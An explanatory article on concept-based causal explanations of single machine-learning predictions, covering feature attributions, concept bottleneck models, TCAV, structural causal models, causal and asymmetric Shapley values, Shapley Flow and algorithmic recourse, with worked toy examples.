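# Concept-based causal explanations: what a structural causal model of a single prediction should contain

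## What are a local explanation, a concept and a structural causal model?

A concept-based causal explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave one particular output, based on properties that people recognise and how those properties influence one another and the output. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, the research field that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. The typical user is someone who has to act on a model's score, such as a doctor who sees a predicted heart attack risk of 0.8 for a patient, or an analyst deciding whether to block a payment. These explanations combine the study of concepts within explainable AI, much of it on image classifiers, with the mathematical theory of cause and effect that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have developed over the last few decades.

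### Explaining one prediction

The black-box model is the trained model whose predictions someone wants to explain. An explainer treats it as a function f that takes an input x, such as a patient's record or a photograph, and returns a score f(x). The explainer does not use the model's inner workings, even when they are open to inspection.

A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why a model gave a particular patient a score of 0.8. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as how heavily it relies on cholesterol across all the patients of a hospital. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature may matter a great deal overall but not in a given case, or the reverse.

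Most local explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor can compare that short list with what she knows about flu. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, collects the black-box model's score for each, and fits a simple linear model to those scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which gives each feature its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This value is the change in the expected score when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

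Lundberg and Lee showed that both methods produce an explanation of the same shape:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is a baseline score, and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The baseline and the SHAP values add up exactly to f(x), but LIME's usual settings do not guarantee this for its attributions.

The function g is itself a small model, and Lundberg and Lee treat every explanation of a prediction as a model of this kind, an interpretable approximation of the original model. A surrogate explainer is a second model that supplies the explanation. Engineers train it to imitate the black-box model's scores, leaving the black-box model unchanged. LIME fits a new surrogate for every prediction, but engineers can also train one surrogate on a large set of inputs and then pass each later case through it. Fidelity measures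 how closely the surrogate's scores match the black-box model's.

### Concepts

A feature is whatever the model takes in, such as a pixel or a column of a table. A concept is a property of the input that a person can name and recognise, such as "yellow belly" in a photograph of a bird or "suspicious device" in an online payment record.

Researchers have never agreed on a stricter definition. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, thought a precise one hard to give and listed desirable properties instead. An example of a concept should mean something on its own, and different people should attach similar meanings to it. Examples of the same concept should look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. The concept should also be important, meaning that the correct prediction of a class depends on its presence. The survey *Concept-Based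 Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) quotes a definition by Poeta and colleagues that also requires a concept to be important to the model's decision, but by default the survey uses a looser definition, in which a concept is a notion that natural language can describe. The looser definition suits local explanation better because it allows for finding that a named property had no effect on the prediction.

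A concept has to be expressed as a number before it can be used in calculations. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function from the input to a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between mean it is present to some degree. Any such function qualifies, even if no person could name it, so whether people can recognise the concept is a separate requirement. Once concepts have values, an explainer can report a concept attribution, which is a number for how much one concept contributed to one prediction.

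Some models have concepts built in. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies models of the form f(g(x)), where g predicts concepts that people have specified and f computes the output from those predictions alone. In the paper's medical example, the model takes an X-ray of a knee, predicts ten clinical properties, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and uses them to grade the severity of osteoarthritis. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the grade, but the trained model needs only the X-ray. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can overwrite that value and the model will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit changes the model's estimate of the concept, not the patient's knee.

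A concept bottleneck model (CBM) usually makes the predictions itself, whereas a surrogate explainer works alongside an already trained model. The basic CBM design does not specify whether one concept influences another, so describing those influences requires a different kind of model.

### A causal model with three variables

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables together with an equation that gives each variable from its direct causes. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, states the usual definition with four parts:

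- the endogenous variables, whose values the model accounts for;
- the exogenous variables, which stand for influences from outside the model;
- the structural equations, one for each endogenous variable;
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

A small example makes this concrete. Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, illustrate their proposal with a toy graph for predicting cardiac arrest, in which smoking affects cholesterol and weight. Cut down to three variables and filled in with invented numbers, such a model could look like this:

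S = U_S

C = 0.2 + 0.3 × S + U_C

R = 0.1 + 0.2 × S + 0.5 × C

S is 1 for a smoker and 0 for anyone else. C is the cholesterol level on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the risk score that the black-box model predicts, not the patient's actual chance of a heart attack. The exogenous variable U_S covers whatever makes a person smoke, and U_C covers everything besides smoking that raises cholesterol, such as diet or inheritance. R has no exogenous variable because the two concepts fully determine the score in this toy case.

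Suppose that half of all patients smoke, and that U_C is 0 for half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers, and 0.3 for everyone else. The population then has four groups of equal size.

| Smokes | U_C | Cholesterol (C) | Predicted risk (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| no | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

The causal graph is the diagram of the SCM. It has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here from smoking to cholesterol and from both smoking and cholesterol to predicted risk. No path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The equations add how much each variable depends on its direct causes. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, because it rules out a direct influence.

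A structural equation runs in one direction, from causes to effect. Algebra lets us rearrange the second equation to give S from C, but the result is no longer a structural equation, because raising a person's cholesterol does not make them smoke. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, remarks that only a few decades ago scientists could not express mathematically the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain.

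### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and the toy model gives a different answer at each.

At the level of association, or seeing, we ask what we can infer from one fact about another. In Pearl's example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss as well. In the table, the predicted risk is 0.70 for patients with cholesterol of 0.8 and 0.20 for patients with cholesterol of 0.2. Anyone with the records could find this gap of 0.5 without a causal model.

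Intervention, or doing, concerns what would follow if someone set a variable to a value by hand. The notation do(C = 0.8) means replacing the equation for cholesterol with the constant 0.8, so that cholesterol no longer depends on smoking, while the rest of the model stays the same. Smokers then score 0.70 and non-smokers 0.50, an average of 0.60. Under do(C = 0.2), they score 0.40 and 0.20, an average of 0.30. The gap between the two averages is 0.3, compared with 0.5 in the records. The other 0.2 came directly from smoking, because in the records everyone with the highest cholesterol smokes and everyone with the lowest does not.

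Counterfactual questions, the level Pearl calls imagining, are about what would have happened in a case that has already occurred. One of his examples is "What if I had not been smoking the past 2 years?" For a patient who smokes, has cholesterol of 0.8 and received a score of 0.70, we could ask what her score would have been had she not smoked. The calculation has three steps, which Karimi calls by their standard names of abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring the exogenous variables from the observed facts. Here, her U_C must be 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3. Action means setting S to 0. Prediction means running the equations again with her U_C unchanged, which gives cholesterol of 0.5 and a score of 0.35.

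The intervention do(S = 0) on the whole population gives an average score of 0.275. That figure would be useful to someone planning a campaign against smoking, but it is the wrong answer for this patient, whose cholesterol would be fairly high even if she had never smoked. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes the same contrast in terms of time. Questions about interventions typically concern future outcomes, while counterfactual questions concern alternatives to past ones.

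The levels form a hierarchy. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but the reverse is not true in general. Pearl argues that sales records alone do not show what would happen if a shop doubled its prices, because customers would react to the new price. A controlled experiment is not enough to answer counterfactual questions, because nobody can rerun a drug trial on the same people without the drug.

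Pearl's barrier applies to data on their own. With a causal graph in hand, ordinary records can sometimes answer a question about an intervention. For a graph in which Z is the only variable that affects both X and Y, Pearl gives the formula

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

which compares cases within each group z and then weights the groups by their size. In the toy model Z would be smoking, X cholesterol and Y the predicted risk. Even then the records have to contain the right cases. No non-smoker in the table has cholesterol of 0.8, so the formula has nothing to work with there, and the figure of 0.60 had to come from the equations.

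A causal local explanation belongs at the top of this hierarchy, the counterfactual level. Pearl lists "Why?" among the typical questions at this level, and Karimi includes the question of why a model made a specific decision for a given input. To answer that question, the explainer needs the equations and the values of the exogenous variables for that case, as well as the causal graph.

### What Moreira and colleagues asked for

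Moreira and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, combined these ideas into a set of requirements for a good explanation. It should use semantic concepts that people can interpret, and it should capture the causal relations between those concepts so that people can reason about the explanation. The method should be efficient; their own explainer produces its output in a single pass, without a separate search for each case. Adding explanations should also not reduce predictive performance. They count efficiency and predictive performance as one requirement, so they list three desiderata.

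As far as Moreira and colleagues knew, no method at the time met them all. They wrote that the mainstream ways of explaining single predictions through concepts gave no causal explanations and made the user trade accuracy for explainability. In a seminar at Imperial College London in June 2024, they illustrated the lack of causal explanations with a CBM for heart attacks. Its concepts were smoking, drinking, exercise, weight and cholesterol, and they argued that it gave no rigorous way to work out what would change if a patient stopped smoking. The nearest predecessor they named was *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020), which learned a causal graph between concepts and predictions but produced only global explanations.

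DiConStruct is a surrogate explainer. For each prediction, it returns a structural causal model (SCM) that connects the concepts with one another and with the black-box model's score. It also returns concept attributions, which it calculates from that SCM.

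## Why explain a prediction in concepts rather than input features?

Moreira and colleagues build their explainer on concepts because they consider feature attributions unsuitable for people who must confirm or correct a model's decisions in real time. These reviewers often do not know what the features stand for. Concepts also give them a statement they can dispute, and because there are few concepts, a causal graph over them is easier to find. These advantages assume that a concept's value tracks the property it is named after, and research on concept bottleneck models (CBMs) has cast doubt on that assumption.

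### Features that mean little to the person checking

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a black-box model that tags a photograph of a red sports car as "positive". A saliency map, which is a feature attribution drawn over an image, highlights the pixels that contributed most. A viewer who sees the car highlighted cannot tell whether the model responded to a car, the colour red or a sporty shape, so she cannot predict what it will do with a red bicycle.

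Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how well people read saliency maps. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption into each image, and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested each network on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. Fifty people recruited online looked at saliency maps and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered to the network. They got the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

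The experiment is stronger evidence against saliency maps than for concepts, because the participants never saw a concept explanation. It also involved only images. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to graphs and tokens (the word fragments that language models take in), since people do not communicate in those units either. The argument is weaker for tables. A column headed "cholesterol" is already a concept that a causal model can use directly, but a column holding the ratio of two running averages must first be translated into one.

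The translation also depends on the reader. Marconato and colleagues point out that a doctor may need an explanation that uses the concept "intraepithelial", which would be gibberish to a patient. *ConceptDistil*, an earlier surrogate explainer tried on a real business problem, produces concept explanations for decision-makers without technical training.

### Statements that people can correct

A radiologist who can spot a falsely reported bone spur has no comparable way to judge an attribution of 0.03 to one pixel.

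Kim and colleagues applied their concept method, TCAV, to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. They found that the model's prediction of grade 1 was sensitive to a type of aneurysm typical of more severe disease. The model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. Based on this finding, the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1, but TCAV provides no way to do that.

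A CBM lets a user act by overwriting concepts. In a bird-identification task, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, found that participants changed 33% of wrongly detected concepts and only 5% of correct ones, although about a third of participants never changed any. With a surrogate explainer, overwriting a concept changes the surrogate's estimate but not the actual score, because the black-box model never receives the concepts. A reviewer can still use the new estimate as a reason to overrule the decision, though this doesn't repair the model.

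### Fewer variables to connect

Moreira and colleagues begin their third argument by noting that the input is the only cause of the black-box model's score, so no hidden outside factor can distort the relation between the two. This makes explaining a model easier than explaining the world. But the input has so many features that neither an expert nor an algorithm has much chance of working out the correct causal graph. There are usually ten to a hundred times fewer concepts than features, and people can drop or merge some concepts if the list is still too long.

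A graph of ten concepts has 45 pairs of variables that an arrow might connect. In the bird experiment, the explainer's input was a list of 512 numbers for each photograph, and a graph of those numbers would have 130,816 pairs.

Karimi reaches a similar view but starts from the network's internal computations. Researchers who trace these computations can recover the network's causal structure exactly, but nobody can follow billions of small components, so he wants methods that group them into variables people understand.

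This argument is plausible, but Moreira and colleagues did not test it. Their experiments compare graphs over concepts and include no graph over features. The smaller graph may also omit something that the model uses, because its list of concepts is short.

### How TCAV works

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, was one of the first methods to explain a trained network through concepts that its users choose. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, an analyst goes through these steps:

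1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 photographs per concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, the numbers that its neurons produce, at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
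4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move slightly in the direction v.
5. Count the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

The fourth step uses a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) stands for the activations that the photograph x produces at the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a zebra score. The gradient ∇h lists how strongly the score responds to each neuron. Suppose the layer has only two neurons, the gradient is (0.4, −0.1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S(x) = 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, so moving towards "striped" raises the score. The fifth step gives the TCAV score:

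TCAV score = (zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

Any two sets of photographs yield some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

S(x) applies to one photograph, while the TCAV score is a global explanation of a class. Computing either requires access to the network's activations and gradients, which a surrogate explainer doesn't need. In the experiment with captions, the TCAV scores closely matched what the networks had relied on. On widely used image classifiers, TCAV linked red to fire engines, stripes to zebras, and the concept "female" to aprons.

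### Sensitivity is not yet cause

The derivative describes the effect of changing the network's activations, not the stripes. It is evidence about stripes only if the vector v represents stripes and nothing else. But v may also represent other features, because the classifier that produces it learns whatever separates the two sets of photographs.

A vector meant to represent one concept can also capture others. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came out on top, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. If a class score rose along that vector, the clothes could be responsible. They also note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have overlapping vectors, so moving along one vector also means moving partly along the other.

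A causal claim would concern do(stripes = 0), which removes the stripes from the same zebra and lets everything that depends on them change accordingly. TCAV never produces a photograph of that zebra, and the slightly shifted activations may not correspond to any photograph. It also has no model of how one concept affects another. Karimi nevertheless lists TCAV among the methods for explaining particular decisions, which requires counterfactuals.

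### Concepts chosen by people and concepts found in the model

In TCAV, most CBMs and DiConStruct, people choose the concepts before training the explainer. The names are familiar, but the model may not use the properties they refer to. Other methods search a network's activations for recurring patterns. Bjøru and colleagues describe these patterns as concepts that matter to the model but that people may not be able to interpret. Someone then has to name them, usually by feeding in labelled examples and looking for a pattern that responds to one label.

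A common tool for this search is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

Researchers now use such dictionaries as a ready-made supply of concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, starts with an empty bottleneck and a black-box "teacher" model. In each round, it takes candidate features only from cases where the two disagree, then adds the one that best explains the bottleneck's current failures. The final model can predict from the first few concepts on its list, so easy inputs need fewer concepts than hard ones. Across six image and two text datasets, it needed fewer concepts than other methods without human labels and stayed close to the black-box model's performance.

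That result makes discovered concepts more practical, since a short list is easier to inspect and to connect in a graph. It does not show whether a person would name each feature correctly. A feature without a reliable name is little more useful than an engineered column to a reviewer who has to dispute a statement about a payment. Human-chosen concepts are still the safer starting point for her, provided their names are accurate.

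### Does "yellow belly" track yellow bellies?

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined CBMs trained on bird photographs and knee X-rays. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues drew saliency maps for individual concepts to see which parts of the image each one depended on. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the three saliency methods they tried highlighted the leg.

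They also ran a test that does not rely on saliency maps. They trained models to grade knees from one clinical property at a time, and compared each with a predictor that received the property's true value. The error in the grade was 0.59 to 0.80 with the true values, depending on the property, but only 0.44 to 0.50 in jointly trained models, where the concept predictor and the output predictor learn together. The jointly trained models could not have done so much better if their concept values had encoded only the property, so those values must also have contained other information about the grade. Researchers call this problem concept leakage.

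Marconato and colleagues offer a definition of what has gone wrong. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each controlling one property of the scene, and a display of the machine's concept values. The machine's concepts are aligned with the person's if she can work out from the display which value belongs to which knob. In the simplest case, where each property can change without affecting the others, every machine concept M must have the form

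M = μ(G, N)

where G is a single property that the person understands, N is independent noise and μ is some function. This form has to meet two conditions:

- As long as G stays fixed, M does not change, whatever happens to the other properties.
- As G increases, the average value of M always moves in the same direction.

A "yellow belly" value would pass if it rose steadily as the belly became yellower and did not change with the wings, pose or background. Depending only on the belly would not be enough, because the value could still vary so erratically that no one could read the colour from it.

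Both conditions describe interventions, so agreement with labels cannot show that they hold. If all the yellow-bellied birds in a dataset, and no others, had dark wings, a dark-wing detector would score perfectly on "yellow belly". The simple form of the definition also does not fit concepts that cause one another, since changing smoking, for example, would change cholesterol too. Marconato and colleagues extend their definition to such cases, which a causal explanation has to handle.

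### Replies to the objection

The saliency evidence is open to doubt. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, and Kim and colleagues had already shown that saliency maps easily mislead people.

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) attributes the problem to the labels instead. In the bird dataset, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so, as Bogani and colleagues explain, a bird photographed from behind can still be labelled "striped breast". A model trained on such labels is more accurate if it uses the whole bird, because the species predicts the label better than the visible breast does. The paper proposes labelling each image separately and marking a concept as present only if it is visible.

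This reply explains the wing maps better than it explains the knees. The X-ray labels already described individual images, and the jointly trained models still had lower errors than the true concept values gave. Training the two predictors separately helped with the knees. When Margeloiu and colleagues trained the concept predictor on concept labels alone and the output predictor on true concept values, the errors rose to between 0.58 and 0.79, close to those from the true values. But these independently trained models produced the same misplaced maps for wings and legs.

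Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training does not prevent the problem because it trains each component to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information. They add a penalty that pushes each component to keep only the information relevant to its concept, which is similar to the first of the two alignment conditions.

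The objection therefore applies to many trained models but doesn't rule out concepts in general. It applies to DiConStruct, which also trains its concept and score predictors together. On the bird photographs, its concept values matched the labels only about 75% of the time. Moreira and colleagues had also reduced each concept to 1 for the most common value and 0 for any other, so a 0 for belly colour would mean only that the belly was not the usual colour.

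### What labels cost

Better labels are part of the remedy, but they take a lot of work to produce. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) lists the need for them among the main limitations of CBMs. Bogani and colleagues used 28,470 concept labels to train predictors for just six bird concepts, while the part of their model that uses concepts to choose between two species needed only 51 birds. Labelling all 112 concepts that Margeloiu and colleagues used, separately for each of the 11,788 photographs, would take about 1.3 million judgements. Labelling the concepts once per species takes only 22,400, so this shortcut is tempting despite the damage it does.

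For fraud detection, Moreira and colleagues had around 5.5 million transactions, too many to label by hand. They started with a small hand-labelled sample and used weak supervision, which produces approximate labels automatically, for the rest.

Language models can now do much of this work for images. A language model proposes concepts for the task, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, discards those that do not fit the images. CLIP also turns each concept word and each image into a vector, and the similarity between the two vectors can replace a human label. Moreira and colleagues mention such methods as a way to reduce human labelling in future versions of DiConStruct.

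*AnyBottle*, however, criticises methods of this kind for using vocabularies larger than any task needs, which undermines the argument that concepts make a small graph possible. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* adds that the proposed concepts may not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. If CLIP gives a photograph a high value for "yellow belly" because it recognises a goldfinch, a concept predictor trained on those values will learn to detect goldfinches rather than yellow bellies.

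## Why should the explanation include the causal relations between concepts?

Moreira and colleagues also require an explanation to include the causal relations between concepts. In one of their fraud cases, "suspicious device" contributed most to the score. The absence of "good customer history" also mattered, partly because it made other suspicious concepts more likely. A list with one number per concept would not show which other concepts customer history affected, even if every concept value tracked the property in its name.

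### The argument

The argument starts from the premise that people who ask why a model gave a score want to know what would have happened otherwise. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) supports this with norm theory, a psychological theory that people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative. For example, an analyst who asks why a payment scored 0.8 may be comparing it with the same payment made from a familiar device.

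The answer depends on how the concepts affect one another. If the device had been familiar, other features of the payment might have been different, and those differences would also have affected the model's output. Similarly, the smoker in the toy model would have had lower cholesterol if she had never smoked.

The usual lists of attributions omit these consequences. Karimi points out that LIME alters the inputs independently of one another and so ignores the causal graph that connects them. The standard SHAP calculation fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where this can produce a husband who has never married.

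The argument for including causal relations applies only when concepts are causally related, as smoking and cholesterol are. If no concept affects any other, a list of concepts loses no information. One could also object that the list could be calculated differently.

### Same weights, opposite rankings

Suppose a fraud model uses two concepts, A for "suspicious device" and B for "unusual delivery address", and its score is

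score = 0.5A + 0.3B

The numbers are invented. A and B are measured in standard deviations above their averages, and the score is the difference from the average score. A payment with A = 1 and B = 1 has a score of 0.80.

In one version, A causes B because a thief who has taken over a device sends the goods to a new address. The equation is B = 0.8A + noise, so the noise for this payment is 0.2. If A had been at its average of 0, B would have been 0.2 and the score 0.06. The total effect of A is therefore 0.74, the sum of its direct effect of 0.5 and an indirect effect of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 through B. Changing B does not change A, so the total effect of B is only its direct effect of 0.30.

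In the other version, B causes A. The shop flags a device because orders from it go to unusual addresses. Now A = 0.8B + noise. The total effect of A is 0.50, because changing A no longer affects B. The total effect of B is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70.

The direct weights are 0.5 and 0.3 in both versions, but the ranking by total effect reverses. An analyst who sees only the direct weights will wrongly conclude, in the second version, that the device mattered more than the address. More payment records would not help her, because the two versions can produce exactly the same data if A, B and the noise all follow bell curves.

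The direct weights correctly measure a narrower effect, the change in the score when one concept changes and the other stays fixed. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of a model should also include causal relations from the outside world.

### Can a list take the relations into account?

A defender of lists can reply that the fault lies in how people usually calculate them. For Shapley values, the calculation has the general form

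φᵢ = Σ_π w(π) × [v(i and everything before it) − v(everything before i)]

Here π is an order in which the features could become known, w(π) is the weight of that order, and v is the expected score given the features known so far. Ordinary Shapley values give every order the same weight. A method can use causal knowledge by changing w or v.

**Asymmetric Shapley values** change w, the weights on the orders in which features are added. Ordinary Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy four axioms. Frye and colleagues drop one of these, symmetry, which requires equal credit for equally informative features, and keep only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. If A causes B, A is added first and receives 0.74, and B receives the remaining 0.06.

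Asymmetric Shapley values can be calculated with very little causal knowledge. For a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, Frye and colleagues specified only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. These values were averages over many people, but the same calculation can be done for one person.

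Asymmetric Shapley values give almost no credit to immediate causes. In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) describe a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery from the season, rain, a sprinkler and the wetness of the pavement. The season receives all the credit, although switching off the sprinkler would change the prediction. Asymmetric values can also jump when nothing about the data or the model has changed. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present. When the output is 1, each feature receives a credit of a quarter. Adding an arrow of zero strength from one feature to the other changes the credits to 0 and a half.

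**Causal Shapley values** keep all the orders and change v. Heskes and colleagues define it with Pearl's do-operator:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

This is the average score after setting the features in S to their actual values. If A causes B, setting B first adds 0.30 and then setting A adds 0.50. In the opposite order, A adds 0.74 and B adds 0.06. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.62 for A and 0.18 for B. The method can also divide A's 0.62 into a direct part of 0.50 and an indirect part of 0.12.

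Heskes and colleagues compared ordinary, asymmetric and causal Shapley values on a model that predicts bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each day. Ordinary Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based mainly on temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The asymmetric values mainly credited the season, while the causal values credited both season and temperature. There is no clear psychological reason to prefer either the asymmetric or the causal values. Heskes and colleagues cite one theory that people imagine causes in several orders, and another that they mainly credit the root cause of a chain of events. They did not test any of the explanations on users.

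**Shapley Flow** assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of to the features. An arrow passes the current value of a cause to its effect. When the method removes an arrow, the effect uses a baseline value of the cause instead. An arrow's credit is the change in the output when the arrow is added, averaged over the permitted orders of adding arrows. If A causes B, the arrow from A to the score receives 0.50, the arrow from A to B 0.24, the arrow from the noise to B 0.06, and the arrow from B to the score 0.30. The credits of the arrows leaving each concept add up to its total effect, which is 0.74 for A and 0.30 for B.

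The table compares the results for the payment with A = 1 and B = 1.

| Calculation | A causes B: credit for A | A causes B: credit for B | B causes A: credit for A | B causes A: credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary Shapley values, treating A and B as independent | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
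| Causal Shapley values | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Shapley Flow, sum of outgoing arrows | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The reply is partly right, because both causal lists correctly reverse their ranking when the arrow between A and B reverses. But someone has to supply the arrow's direction. The software package *shapr* (2025) offers asymmetric and causal Shapley values, and both require the user to enter at least a partial causal order. For causal values, the user must also state which groups of features are confounded, meaning that they share an outside cause.

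The finished list also contains less information than the graph used to compute it. A model with the score 0.62A + 0.18B and two unrelated concepts would have the same causal Shapley values as the payment model. Returning A to its average would lower the score by 0.62 in that model and by 0.74 in the payment model, but a reader could not tell the two apart from the list. Much of this loss comes from requiring the entries to add up to the score. The total effects of A and B add up to 1.04 because both include the 0.24 that passes from A through B, so a list that must add up to 0.80 has to count that 0.24 for only one of them or split it between them.

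Shapley Flow avoids this loss, but it has to return a graph with a number on every arrow instead of a list. It also needs the whole causal graph, whereas the other two methods can work with a partial order.

Attributions are still useful alongside a causal graph. Wang and colleagues point out that a graph can answer individual counterfactual questions, but that summarising many such answers is a separate problem. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, and no reviewer will go through them all. This is a good reason to return the attributions together with the model that produced them, as Moreira and colleagues do.

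### Advice that ignores consequences

Leaving out causal relations is most obviously harmful when someone acts on the explanation. Algorithmic recourse means reversing an unfavourable decision made by an algorithm, for instance by finding out what a rejected loan applicant could do to be accepted. A common approach is to find the smallest change to a person's data that would reverse the decision and recommend it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that this advice can require too much or fail altogether.

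In their loan example, an applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds her salary to five times her balance and requires a total of $225,000. She has $200,000. The usual method would tell her to raise her salary to $100,000 or her balance to $30,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

If her salary rises to $85,000, her balance rises by $3,000 to $28,000, and her total reaches $225,000. She therefore needs a raise of only $10,000, rather than the $25,000 given in the advice.

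In their other example, a team wants to improve its rice harvest and can choose where to plant. A counterfactual explanation might recommend higher ground. But the temperature drops by about 1 °C for every 100 metres of height, and the cold may cancel the benefit, leaving the predicted harvest unchanged. The farmers would then have moved their field without improving the harvest, whereas the loan applicant would at least have got her loan.

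Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the variables named in the advice is guaranteed to work if and only if those variables affect none of the others. A person could try to hold everything else still, but that may be difficult or impossible. For example, a farmer who moves to a higher field cannot keep the temperature the same. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the set of interventions that reverses the decision with the least effort, taking into account their effects on other variables. They calculate those effects for the individual by abduction, action and prediction.

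A graph alone is not enough for this. If the applicant saved 20% of her salary instead of 30%, the graph would still have the same arrow from salary to balance, but a salary of $85,000 would leave her $5,000 short. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) shows that nobody can guarantee successful advice without the true structural equations. It also proposes ways to find actions that are likely to work when only the graph is known.

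Recourse is the best practical case for including causal relations, but it involves an applicant who will change her own circumstances and apply again. The real consequences of a raise therefore matter to her. A fraud reviewer deciding whether to approve or block a payment will not change the customer's history. She may need the relations to judge whether several warning signs have a common source, but the recourse examples provide no evidence that they would help her.

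### Is the true causal model necessary?

Karimi, who also worked on the recourse papers, makes a much broader claim in his 2026 position paper. He argues that explainable AI as a whole needs the true SCM of the system in question. He sorts the field's questions into six, two for each of Pearl's levels:

- At the level of association, the questions are what explains the distribution of the data and which underlying factors produce it.
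- At the level of intervention, they are how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work.
- At the counterfactual level, they are why the model made a specific decision and why a different input would have changed it.

He calls an answer accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true SCM predicts. His first theorem is that the true SCM is enough to answer all six questions, provided that the graph has no cycles, no common cause is missing, and the exogenous variables are well defined. This follows almost directly from the definition, because an SCM determines the distribution of the data and the result of every intervention and counterfactual, and the definition makes those results the correct answers.

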